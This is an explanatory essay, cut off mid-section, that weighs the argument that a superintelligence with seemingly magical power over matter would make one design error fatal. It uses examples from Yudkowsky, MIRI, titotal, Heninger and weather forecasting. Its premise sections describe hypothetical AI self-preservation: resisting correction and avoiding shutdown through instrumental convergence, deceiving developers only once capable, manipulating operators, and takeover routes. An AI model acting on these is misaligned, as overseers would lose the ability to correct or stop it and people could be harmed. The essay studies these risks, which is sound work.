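# Whether a superintelligence with seemingly magical power over matter would make a single error decisive for humanity

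## The argument and its five premises

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. Some writers on AI risk argue that such a system could reshape the physical world by means people would not understand, and that a single mistake in its design or goals could therefore cause human extinction. The best-known defenders of this argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Its critics include physicists, economists, and other researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

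That definition sets a high bar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), requires only an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. The difference matters because humanity would defend itself collectively, so the argument needs a system that can outthink large, coordinated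 groups and not just any one person.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its makers, or people generally, want. Misalignment doesn't require hatred. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares it to builders who have nothing against ants but destroy their colonies because they are in the way of a new suburb.

A capability ceiling is a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome, or a point beyond which more intelligence adds little. The speed of light is a ceiling of the first kind. Tic-tac-toe is an example of the second, because a careful child can already play it perfectly and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

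Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if it were misaligned. Engineers normally learn from failures such as collapsed bridges and exploded rockets, but no engineers would survive a failure on the first critical try.

### What "magic" means here

In 1968 Arthur C. Clarke wrote that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", now known as Clarke's third law. The law is about how a device looks to someone watching it work. Yudkowsky uses "magic" more strictly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagines showing people of the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner before the machine runs. They still could not work out from the design why the air comes out cold.

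In this argument, magic is an effect whose cause people could not understand even if shown the design beforehand, because it uses regularities they do not know. An air conditioner would have been magic to a medieval smith. It compresses a vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors, so the vapour gives off heat there and turns to liquid. The liquid then expands and evaporates indoors, which draws heat out of the room. The smith could follow every pipe in a drawing of the machine but would not understand why it cooled the room, because nobody had yet worked out how pressure, boiling point and heat depend on one another.

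The stricter wording implies that reading an AI's plans and refusing the bad ones is not enough to guard against magic in Yudkowsky's sense. That safeguard depends on people recognising a dangerous design on sight, which they could not do with magic of this kind.

Yudkowsky gave the example while writing about human minds. He cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how poorly people understand the brain, and infers that a superintelligence could manipulate its operators in ways they could not follow. Extending the example to matter is debatable, because physicists know the laws that govern atoms at everyday energies far better than anyone in the thirteenth century knew the behaviour of gases. That leaves less room for surprises from unknown laws, but people can know every rule in a domain and still be ignorant of most of what follows from those rules. The rules of Go fit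 on a page, yet *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts that the champion Ke Jie concluded from a version of AlphaGo that no human had come near the truth of the game.

Whether people can understand a feat is a separate question from whether it is possible. The air conditioner would have been unintelligible in 1250, but it would have obeyed the laws of thermodynamics then as it does now. Anyone can understand the idea of a message that travels faster than light, but no machine can send one. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list limits on it: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the time that real experiments and construction take, the finite precision of measurements, and the problems that no computer can solve quickly or at all. They also concede that these limits seldom settle a concrete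 question, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. If nobody can see how to perform some feat, that is weak evidence that it is impossible and no evidence that it is possible.

### How the argument developed

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known statement of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

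The idea of rearranging matter came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, not from Good's passage. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines and products by positioning molecules or atoms precisely. For some years writers treated nanotechnology and superintelligence as separate dangers. Bostrom (2009) still lists them separately, saying that nanotechnology might yield weapons far more powerful than thermonuclear bombs and that superintelligent machines might decide whether humanity has a future.

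Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, supplied the link between them. In this chapter, which had circulated as a draft since 2006, he argued that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun overlook that intelligence produced guns. Humans had no notable claws or armour and won their place by inventing things no other species could have anticipated. The 2006 draft also makes two distinctions that remain useful. The first is between ability and motive. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that it would, and Yudkowsky calls the mistake of assuming so the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. The second is between technical failure, where the AI does not work the way its builders think, and philosophical failure, where it works as designed but the builders chose the wrong design.

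*AGI Ruin* combined the parts of the argument in 2022, using nanotechnology as the worked example of physical power and the first critical try as the reason people could not recover. Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter and independent statement from the same year, does not depend on a particular weapon. It argues that a superintelligence could prepare many routes to power at once and would need only one to work. Drexler has also shifted his emphasis, and in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* he calls AI pivotal and physical technologies secondary.

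### The premises, and who disputes them

The argument needs five claims.

- **Ceiling premise:** abilities far above the human level are physically possible and can be reached.
- **Matter premise:** such abilities can be turned quickly into power over the physical world that does not depend on human help.
- **Goal premise:** one mistake in design or goals can be enough to set such a system against human survival.
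- **Rivals premise:** no other AI, state or defence could stop the faulty system in time.
- **No-repair premise:** the mistake would not be found before it mattered and could not be corrected afterwards.

Support for the ceiling premise extends well beyond MIRI. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts whole collectives of AI systems. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of Go to far beyond any human player in three days. It also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can add processors, whereas the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. The dispute is mostly about how far and how fast AI will advance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", with effects that societies can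 absorb as they absorbed earlier ones. The Google DeepMind team leaves that possibility open and notes that research could require ever more effort for each further gain. Go also favors MIRI's argument because a program can play itself millions of times at almost no cost, which isn't possible for most tasks in the physical world.

Many of the critics dispute the matter premise. Yudkowsky asserts in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently capable system with even a moderate channel to the outside world would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure. His example is tiny self-copying machines of diamond-like carbon. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, whose author consulted the physicist Philip Moriarty, challenges that example. Blake Richards and co-authors argue on economic grounds that an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and so would have reason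 to keep them alive until machines ran the entire economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and sway people with persuasive messages. That answer is weaker than it looks, because markets and persuasion give power through people, and the premise concerns power without them. An AI that still needs people to run the power stations has reason to keep them alive.

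MIRI grants that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because tests take time. It replies that a fast thinker would plan each test as carefully as space probe designers plan theirs, and would need fewer tests.

"One mistake" in the goal premise can mean two different things. Torres argues that a superintelligence whose goals are "even slightly misaligned" with ours could cause extinction, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly does not reach someone ninety per cent like the person one wanted. Yudkowsky and MIRI are more worried that developers cannot install a chosen goal at all. Training rewards behaviour that developers can observe, and according to MIRI it tends to produce systems that pursue unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal, much as evolution "selected" for offspring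 but gave humans a taste for sugar and fat. Yudkowsky would also accept an imperfect result. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would take a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, and that practically all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of extinction below near certainty. An experiment showing that slight misalignment is harmless would therefore count against Torres's claim but not MIRI's.

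The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects both versions. He says that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that being intelligent does not imply wanting to dominate. The usual reply is that no wish to dominate is necessary. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. It does not address the objection of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which is about the goals a superintelligent system would have in the first place. She does not believe that such a system would be indifferent to human values.

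Yudkowsky expects that several superintelligences with different goals would strike bargains with one another and leave humanity out. In the same essay, he expects that five more actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. Together, these forecasts mean that the rivals premise holds only if the first system acts well before those two years are up or later systems side with it. Nielsen considers the best sceptical response to be controls on equipment for making biological agents, police and intelligence work, and other AI systems on the defenders' side. He thinks these measures will work well in the short term but doubts them over a longer period, because abilities may jump faster than institutions can adapt.

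The argument for the no-repair premise is that developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on that training once it is strong. *AGI Ruin* gives deliberate deception as an example of a fault that might first appear only at high ability, after developers have drawn their lessons from weaker systems. MIRI adds that a strongly goal-directed system would resist correction, because a version with altered goals would no longer serve its present ones. Alignment researchers disagree about how much room for error the first critical try would allow.

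People outside the field often object that there would be many chances to intervene. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice an AI trying to kill them and turn off the computers, though he has since voiced concern about existential risk from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues divide these chances into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They find the later ones unpromising because the system could by then do more than the objectors assume. Their criticism does not rule out the earlier ones, which include MIRI's own remedy, an international halt to development.

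### Extinction and loss of control

People could lose control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer stop or correct it, without going extinct. The system might take over the world but leave humans alive in a small part of it. MIRI gives three reasons why loss of control could lead to extinction: the system could use the matter and energy people live on, it could kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or its industry could heat and pollute the planet until nothing biological survived. Each reason assumes that the system cares very little about people or not at all. Even a slight concern for human survival might change the outcome, because the system would have a whole planet's resources to draw on.

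Humanity could also go extinct without losing control of AI. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whoever wields it. An obedient system could help a doomsday cult make a weapon without being misaligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse think in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and they count AI-enabled autocracy and new weapons of mass destruction among the resulting problems. Philosophers often use "existential risk" to include a permanent dystopia. The five premises concern only a faulty system that kills everyone, so a person can reject them and still be very worried about AI.

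### Combining the premises

Suppose a reader gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is the product:

P(all five) = P(ceiling) × P(matter, given ceiling) × P(goal, given both) × P(rivals, given those three) × P(no repair, given those four)

If every factor is 0.95, the product is 0.77. With 0.8 throughout it is 0.33, and with 0.5 it is 0.03. Somebody who finds each step quite likely, at 0.8, should still bet against the whole chain. (For this purpose one has to read "can be enough" in the goal premise as "would be enough". A bare possibility carries no probability with it.)

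The same arithmetic gives the probability each step would need to match published estimates of extinction risk. MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. If all of that risk came through these five steps, each would need a probability of about 0.98. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested 10 per cent over twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, which would require about 0.63 per step. These conversions are rough, since both estimates cover every way AI might kill everyone.

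Multiplication can also give a figure that is much too low when the premises tend to be true or false together. The most common mistake is to multiply the overall probability of each premise instead of its probability given that the earlier ones are true. Suppose there are even odds that intelligence confers enormous leverage over the world or only a little. In the first case every premise has a probability of 0.9, and in the second 0.1. Each premise then averages 0.5, and multiplying five of those gives 0.03. But half the time the chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and the other half it is almost zero. The overall chance is therefore about 0.30, roughly ten times higher.

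Underestimates can also arise when several routes could satisfy a premise. If a superintelligence had three independent ways to gain physical power, each with a 0.4 chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. Refuting one route would lower that chance only to 0.64.

The estimate can also be too high. If all three routes depend on the same doubtful ability, such as designing complicated machines correctly with hardly any experiments, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works falls back towards 0.4. A long list of scenarios strengthens the argument only to the extent that the scenarios have different weak points. Some premises may also make others less likely. If AI improves steadily across many companies, very high abilities become easier to reach, but the first dangerous system is more likely to face others nearly as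 strong.

### AI in late 2026

No existing system is a superintelligence by the definition above, though AI systems now do some work that few human teams could match. Genewein and colleagues list results including a proof about the equations of fluid flow under an outside force, faster methods for multiplying matrices (the grids of numbers that much of computing relies on), and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The same researchers find that AI is clearly weak at learning continually from new experience, handling very long stretches of material, and planning robustly. Most of the successes are in mathematics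 and software, where a machine can test an answer in seconds and easily try again. These successes give considerable support to the ceiling premise but much less to the matter premise.

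## Inferring physics from a falling apple, predicting a game of pinball

If intelligence has a low ceiling, it should limit what a mind can know. Perfect reasoning is little use without the relevant data, and some events may be impossible to predict even for someone who understands exactly what causes them. People who argue about superintelligence have examined these possibilities through deliberately small examples, using a falling apple for the first and a game of pinball for the second.

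### A message in the stars

In 2008 Yudkowsky published the short story "That Alien Message", set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, one per second, timed so that the pattern appears only from Earth. The changes can be read as ones and zeros, which form an image of about 4.2 million bits over seven weeks. A second and third image follow at ten-year intervals. Some physicists guess from the first image that it is a flat picture of a five-dimensional world. The second fits that guess and shows things moving, the third shows how the motion changes, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

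The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim aliens who run humanity's universe on a computer. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. The humans think so much faster than the aliens that they can take over the aliens' world in about three days of alien time.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody, not even Einstein, has come close to using all the information in what they see. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's theory.

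The claim rests on a simple result about evidence. Suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit of data, and that the hypotheses predicting a one have a combined probability of p. If a one arrives, it eliminates all the others, which had a probability of 1 − p. If a zero arrives, it eliminates a probability of p. The share that a reasoner should expect to eliminate is therefore

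p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

On average, one observed bit eliminates at most half of the probability a reasoner has spread across its hypotheses, and it eliminates half only when the reasoner considers both values of the bit equally likely. A bit that the reasoner could already predict with 90 per cent confidence eliminates 18 per cent on average.

Each unpredictable bit can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so twenty bits can narrow a million equally likely hypotheses to about one, and thirty can do the same for a billion. A small webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits, and the equations of general relativity would probably fit in a file of a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits. If even one bit in 500 carried information about gravity, a single frame would be enough to pick out the theory. Yudkowsky agrees with critics who say there is a limit to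 what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but he thinks they badly underestimate that limit.

The theoretical best case is Solomonoff induction, which starts with every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program, halves the initial probability for each extra bit of program length, and then updates on the data. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses this method to predict the results of its actions and picks those with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent can do better on average across all computable worlds, if simpler worlds count for more. No computer can run AIXI, so it marks the upper end of intelligence but doesn't show how close a real machine could come.

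The organiser of an online contest tried a small version of the story by posting an unexplained binary message and giving readers two weeks to work out what had produced it. According to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, they needed two days. This mildly supports Yudkowsky, but the solvers could recover the short program behind the message because it determined every bit they had, whereas general relativity might make no detectable difference to a video of an apple.

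### What a video of an apple contains

Fifteen years after the story appeared, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, took the claim apart in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*

titotal accepts that the first few frames would reveal a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its middle shift further than marks near its edge, and some vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame, the AI could notice that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns shrink fast, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first twenty showed. Counting raw bits is misleading for a similar reason. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on has a great many pixels and almost no information.

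Under Newton's law of gravitation, any two masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else disturbed them, each would move a little over a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing force by mass, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Thousands of videos might not help, because two apples side by side alter the flow of air between them, which could make them drift together every time. To an AI that had never heard of the Earth, two apples falling at the same rate and staying the same distance apart would look like evidence that objects do not attract each other.

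Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in a laboratory in the 1790s. He needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance that twisted on a wire, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal points out that an experiment like that has to be done deliberately.

The AI could also explain the fall in other ways. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might have an unseen property like electric charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. A reasoner that prefers simple theories would not start with Newton's explanation, which requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre roughly a million times further away than anything in view.

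The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal's side, because Einstein began with much the same thought. He realised that someone in a small closed box could not tell gravity from steady acceleration, and built general relativity on that idea. A good enough mathematician might well reach the theory by thinking about a falling apple. But the video could not confirm it, and a short calculation shows how far it would be from doing so.

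Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of roughly GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That is about 7 parts in 10 billion, or 3.5 nanometres over a five-metre fall. If the picture is 1,000 pixels high and just covers the fall, each pixel spans five millimetres, which is more than a million times larger.

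Even the inverse-square part of Newton's law would be undetectable. Gravity is slightly stronger at the bottom of the fall than at the top, but compared with a constant pull this shifts the apple by only about 1.3 micrometres, or a four-thousandth of a pixel. Even a much sharper camera would not reveal general relativity. The relativistic correction is almost the same all the way down, so an AI that did not already know the Earth's mass would infer a very slightly different strength of gravity.

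Astronomers distinguished the two theories by observing effects near the Sun. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Detecting the first effect took many decades of telescope observations, and for the second, astronomers had to photograph stars during a total eclipse.

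### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they appear to, because thinking of a theory is different from having evidence for it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, keeps the two apart:

P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)] × [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)]

If both theories predict the same pixels, the ratio in the first pair of square brackets is 1, and the video doesn't change the odds. A superintelligence could have general relativity on its list before it saw an apple, just as Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it. But the frames would not move the theory above Newton's on that list.

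How high general relativity would rank at the start is debatable. Einstein's field equations fit on one short line in compact notation, so they might look about as simple as Newton's law to a mind fluent in the geometry. Written out in full, they are much longer, and Einstein had reasons to prefer them that a video does not provide, such as the laws of electromagnetism and experiments on the speed of light. The law of gravity is also only a small part of any hypothesis that predicts actual pixels. The hypothesis must also cover the camera, the lighting and the apple, and a quite different law might rank higher because it makes those parts simpler. titotal's illustrations of an apple and some grass, for example, are computer graphics, and the code that generated them contains neither theory of gravity.

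As titotal admits, no real AI would be so short of data. A system trained on the internet would already have read about Newton and Einstein. But a shortage of data would matter in areas where nobody has done the experiments yet, and a system trying to build something entirely new would soon reach such an area.

Yang, Wang and colleagues put twelve AI models in something like this position in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026). The models explored 15 simulated rooms containing balls and boxes, and in 14 of them the researchers had secretly changed one law of physics. In one room, a force drove a red ball north but paused for ten time steps whenever the model pushed or threw anything. The models could move objects, build instruments and choose what to investigate. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law correctly and supported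 it with experiments.

GPT-6-Astra managed this in 16.7 per cent of its attempts, and the other eleven models never did. Claude-Opus-5 also stated the right law 16.7 per cent of the time, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. GPT-6-Astra's experiments supported what it wrote in 97.6 per cent of cases, but it usually described only part of the law, or none of it. A clue about each room raised its discovery rate to 28.6 per cent. Taking away its ability to build instruments cut the rate to 4.8 per cent.

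In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping to the other colour, and more collisions between red and blue could not have shown which. GPT-6-Astra knocked two red balls together, and they stayed red, which ruled out flipping. A far more intelligent system would still have needed to run that experiment, though it would probably have thought of it sooner.

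Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a system has found the underlying law, either. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict planets' paths even in solar systems it had not seen. When the researchers then trained it to give the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one set of data to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with training data of 20 billion tokens, the small units such models divide their input into. The model was tiny by current standards, so the result does not show the limit of what larger models could learn, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring deep understanding from good forecasts.

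### Whether better reasoning can replace data

A superintelligence might try to make up for missing data by improving its own reasoning. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that this would not take it very far. He is responding to Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, or "recalcitrance". If effort grows with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might also grow, since a system would probably find the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate and there is no explosion.

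Benthall then looks at prediction, because so many other abilities depend on it. A system that predicts by Bayes' theorem can improve in four ways:

- It can do the calculation more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can do the calculation faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior beliefs, but before it has any evidence it has no intelligent way to choose them.
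- It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

Self-modification alone therefore runs out of room, and further progress depends on hardware and data.

Benthall shows that a limit exists, but not that it is close. Exact Bayesian calculation over a rich set of hypotheses is far beyond any computer, so better approximations could keep bringing gains for a very long time. AlphaGo Zero could improve so much by playing itself because everything about Go follows from the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains more generally how this can happen. For an observer with limited computing power, computation can create usable information. The classical result that a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

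This weakens Benthall's argument for questions whose answers follow from what a system already knows, which includes mathematics and much of engineering design. His argument holds for facts that a system has to observe, such as the mass of a planet outside the picture. But even there it offers limited reassurance, because AI companies spend heavily on more hardware and data for their systems.

### Why nobody can predict a pinball

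Some events remain unpredictable even to someone who knows the laws of physics and has excellent data. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people would be at a serious disadvantage against a superintelligence if they were far below the ceiling on many important skills. One of its researchers, Heninger (2023), tries to show in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* that the ceiling is low on some skills. The paper describes a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces between three round disks without friction or loss of speed. Anyone who knew exactly where the ball started could work out its path with a ruler and compass.

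Suppose the disks have a radius R and stand a distance L apart. Now picture two possible paths for the ball, side by side and separated by a tiny distance e₀. Because the disk is round, the two paths meet it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and these directions differ by an angle of at least e₀/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2e₀/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk they are at least 2L/R times as far apart as they were before. Call that factor k. If every bounce multiplies the error by k, then after n bounces

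eₙ = e₀ × kⁿ

With k = 10, which corresponds to disks with a radius of two centimetres placed ten centimetres apart, an error of a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, grows to a centimetre in eight bounces. Predicting each further bounce requires a measurement ten times as precise. Heninger puts the disks five centimetres apart, which gives k = 5, and finds that the same error grows to 2.4 centimetres in twelve bounces. One path could then hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it.

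Better instruments extend the prediction very little when errors grow this fast. On Heninger's table, someone with a camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Making the camera a million times more precise, so that it locates the ball to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit on precision because quantum mechanics rules out exact knowledge of both position and speed. That is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. The uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram ball, although no real machine comes close. But even ten million times more precision would raise the number of predictable bounces only from twelve to about twenty-two.

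A system is chaotic when small errors grow exponentially in this way. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) suspect that human behaviour is partly chaotic, because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond to what it said, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They leave open whether chaos in neurons affects the brain as a whole. They also accept that the average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable when the details are not, and averages may be enough to influence a large number of people.

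### Steering instead of predicting

Expert pinball players, Heninger writes, catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it out of the chaotic parts of the table, rather than trying to predict twelve bounces. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* focused on this point. One notes that some professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they get tired. Heninger's conclusion is about skill, although the calculation limits only prediction.

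The formula for the error shows why a player can control the ball without predicting its whole path. Suppose the player can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows fivefold, to half a millimetre, before the next correction brings it back to a tenth. Because the error never compounds, the player can keep going for a thousand bounces without atomic precision. Engineers use fast feedback in experimental fusion reactors to confine hot, turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A pendulum will even balance upside down without any prediction if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough. Chaos can also help someone who can intervene, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later.

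An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on the chaotic details. A builder puts a roof on a house without knowing which days it will rain. In pinball, an agent that cared only about its score could cheat by moving the ball with a magnet.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, since humans also plan successfully in a world full of chaotic systems. Chaos would limit a superintelligence to just above human ability only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Those who make the argument would find that hard to defend, because few of them expect scientific progress to stop.

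Steering the ball, however, requires sensors and something to push with, both close to the ball and fast enough to act before the error grows. An AI that can only read and write text has neither for most of the physical world. Until it acquires them, or persuades people to act for it, the limit on prediction applies to it in full. Answering the chaos argument by appealing to control therefore assumes part of the premise that a superintelligence would have seemingly magical power over matter.

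### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting is a practical test of these arguments, since the atmosphere is chaotic and nobody can yet steer it. Meteorologists have long believed that useful day-by-day forecasts cannot extend beyond about two weeks. Many also doubted that a program could learn to forecast from past weather alone, which by one estimate would take 10³⁰ years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based simulations on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

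*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The training data leave out the small, fast motions of the atmosphere, where errors grow quickest. A model can learn from such data how those motions typically affect large-scale weather without picking up the errors they generate. The researchers compared two versions of the AI system Pangu-Weather. The version that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances an hour at a time did so for only 2.0.

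This comparison isn't convincing by itself, because an hourly model has to take 24 times as many steps, and each one can go wrong. But the researchers found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical system, where they could control exactly how much detail the training data contained. AI forecasters seem to have overcome a supposed barrier by avoiding the chaos, as pinball professionals do. The estimate of 10³⁰ years was very wrong about what AI could do, but the two-week limit has held up better so far.

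Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, do challenge it. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather of 2020. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days. But they had to know the outcome to find the right adjustments, and whether forecasters could find them in advance is an open question. The adjustments cut GraphCast's error at ten days by 86 per cent. In Pangu-Weather, the same starting conditions cut the error by 21 per cent at best, at four days, which suggests the adjustments were partly compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

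Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models usually lack the explosive growth of tiny errors that is supposed to cause the two-week limit. If GraphCast lacks it too, then its long forecasts are weak evidence that the real atmosphere has no such limit.

### The limits that physics and logic set

The apple, pinball and weather examples all involve limits on what anyone can observe or control. Genewein and colleagues list these among six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

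| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing travels faster than light. Erasing information costs energy, computation has a maximum speed, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. |
| Real time | Organisms, economies and other processes that are too complex to simulate precisely unfold at their own pace. |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy. The rest take time, energy and materials to build. |
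| Ignorance, observation and control | Knowledge is incomplete and every measurement has finite precision. |
| Complexity | Some problems require impractical amounts of computing in the worst case. |
| Logic | Some mathematical statements have no proof or disproof within a given system, and no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever stop. |

Because these limits differ so much, a superintelligence could be enormously better than people at one task and barely better at another. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine running on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain, could erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. By common estimates, the brain's synapses pass perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second at most. A signal is not the same as an erased bit, but a gap of several millionfold leaves plenty of room for faster thinking.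 Pinball predictions can improve very little, since measuring a million times more precisely extends them by fewer than nine bounces.

The list still leaves most concrete questions open, such as whether a superintelligence could simulate an entire human brain. Genewein and colleagues also caution that intelligence far above the human level would not guarantee the ability to reshape matter at will with nanobots. Even a mathematical proof that a problem is hard may not rule out useful solutions, because such proofs often concern the worst case, and good approximate answers to the cases people care about can be much easier to find.

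## Protein folding and 3-SAT, two problems thought out of reach

Many supposed limits on what a superintelligence could do are less well established than the speed of light. In 2020, an AI system accurately predicted the shapes of proteins, a problem that had looked out of reach partly because computer scientists had proved that a simplified version of it is hard. In October 2026, AI models at two companies found a fundamentally faster way to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Capable people had searched for one for decades and failed, so it too had looked out of reach.

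### The number of ways to fold a chain

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Haemoglobin, for example, carries oxygen in pockets that exist only once its chains have folded. In Yudkowsky's scenario for how a superintelligence could gain physical power, made-to-order proteins are the first step towards tougher machines, so the scenario depends on whether the superintelligence could predict the shape a given chain will take.

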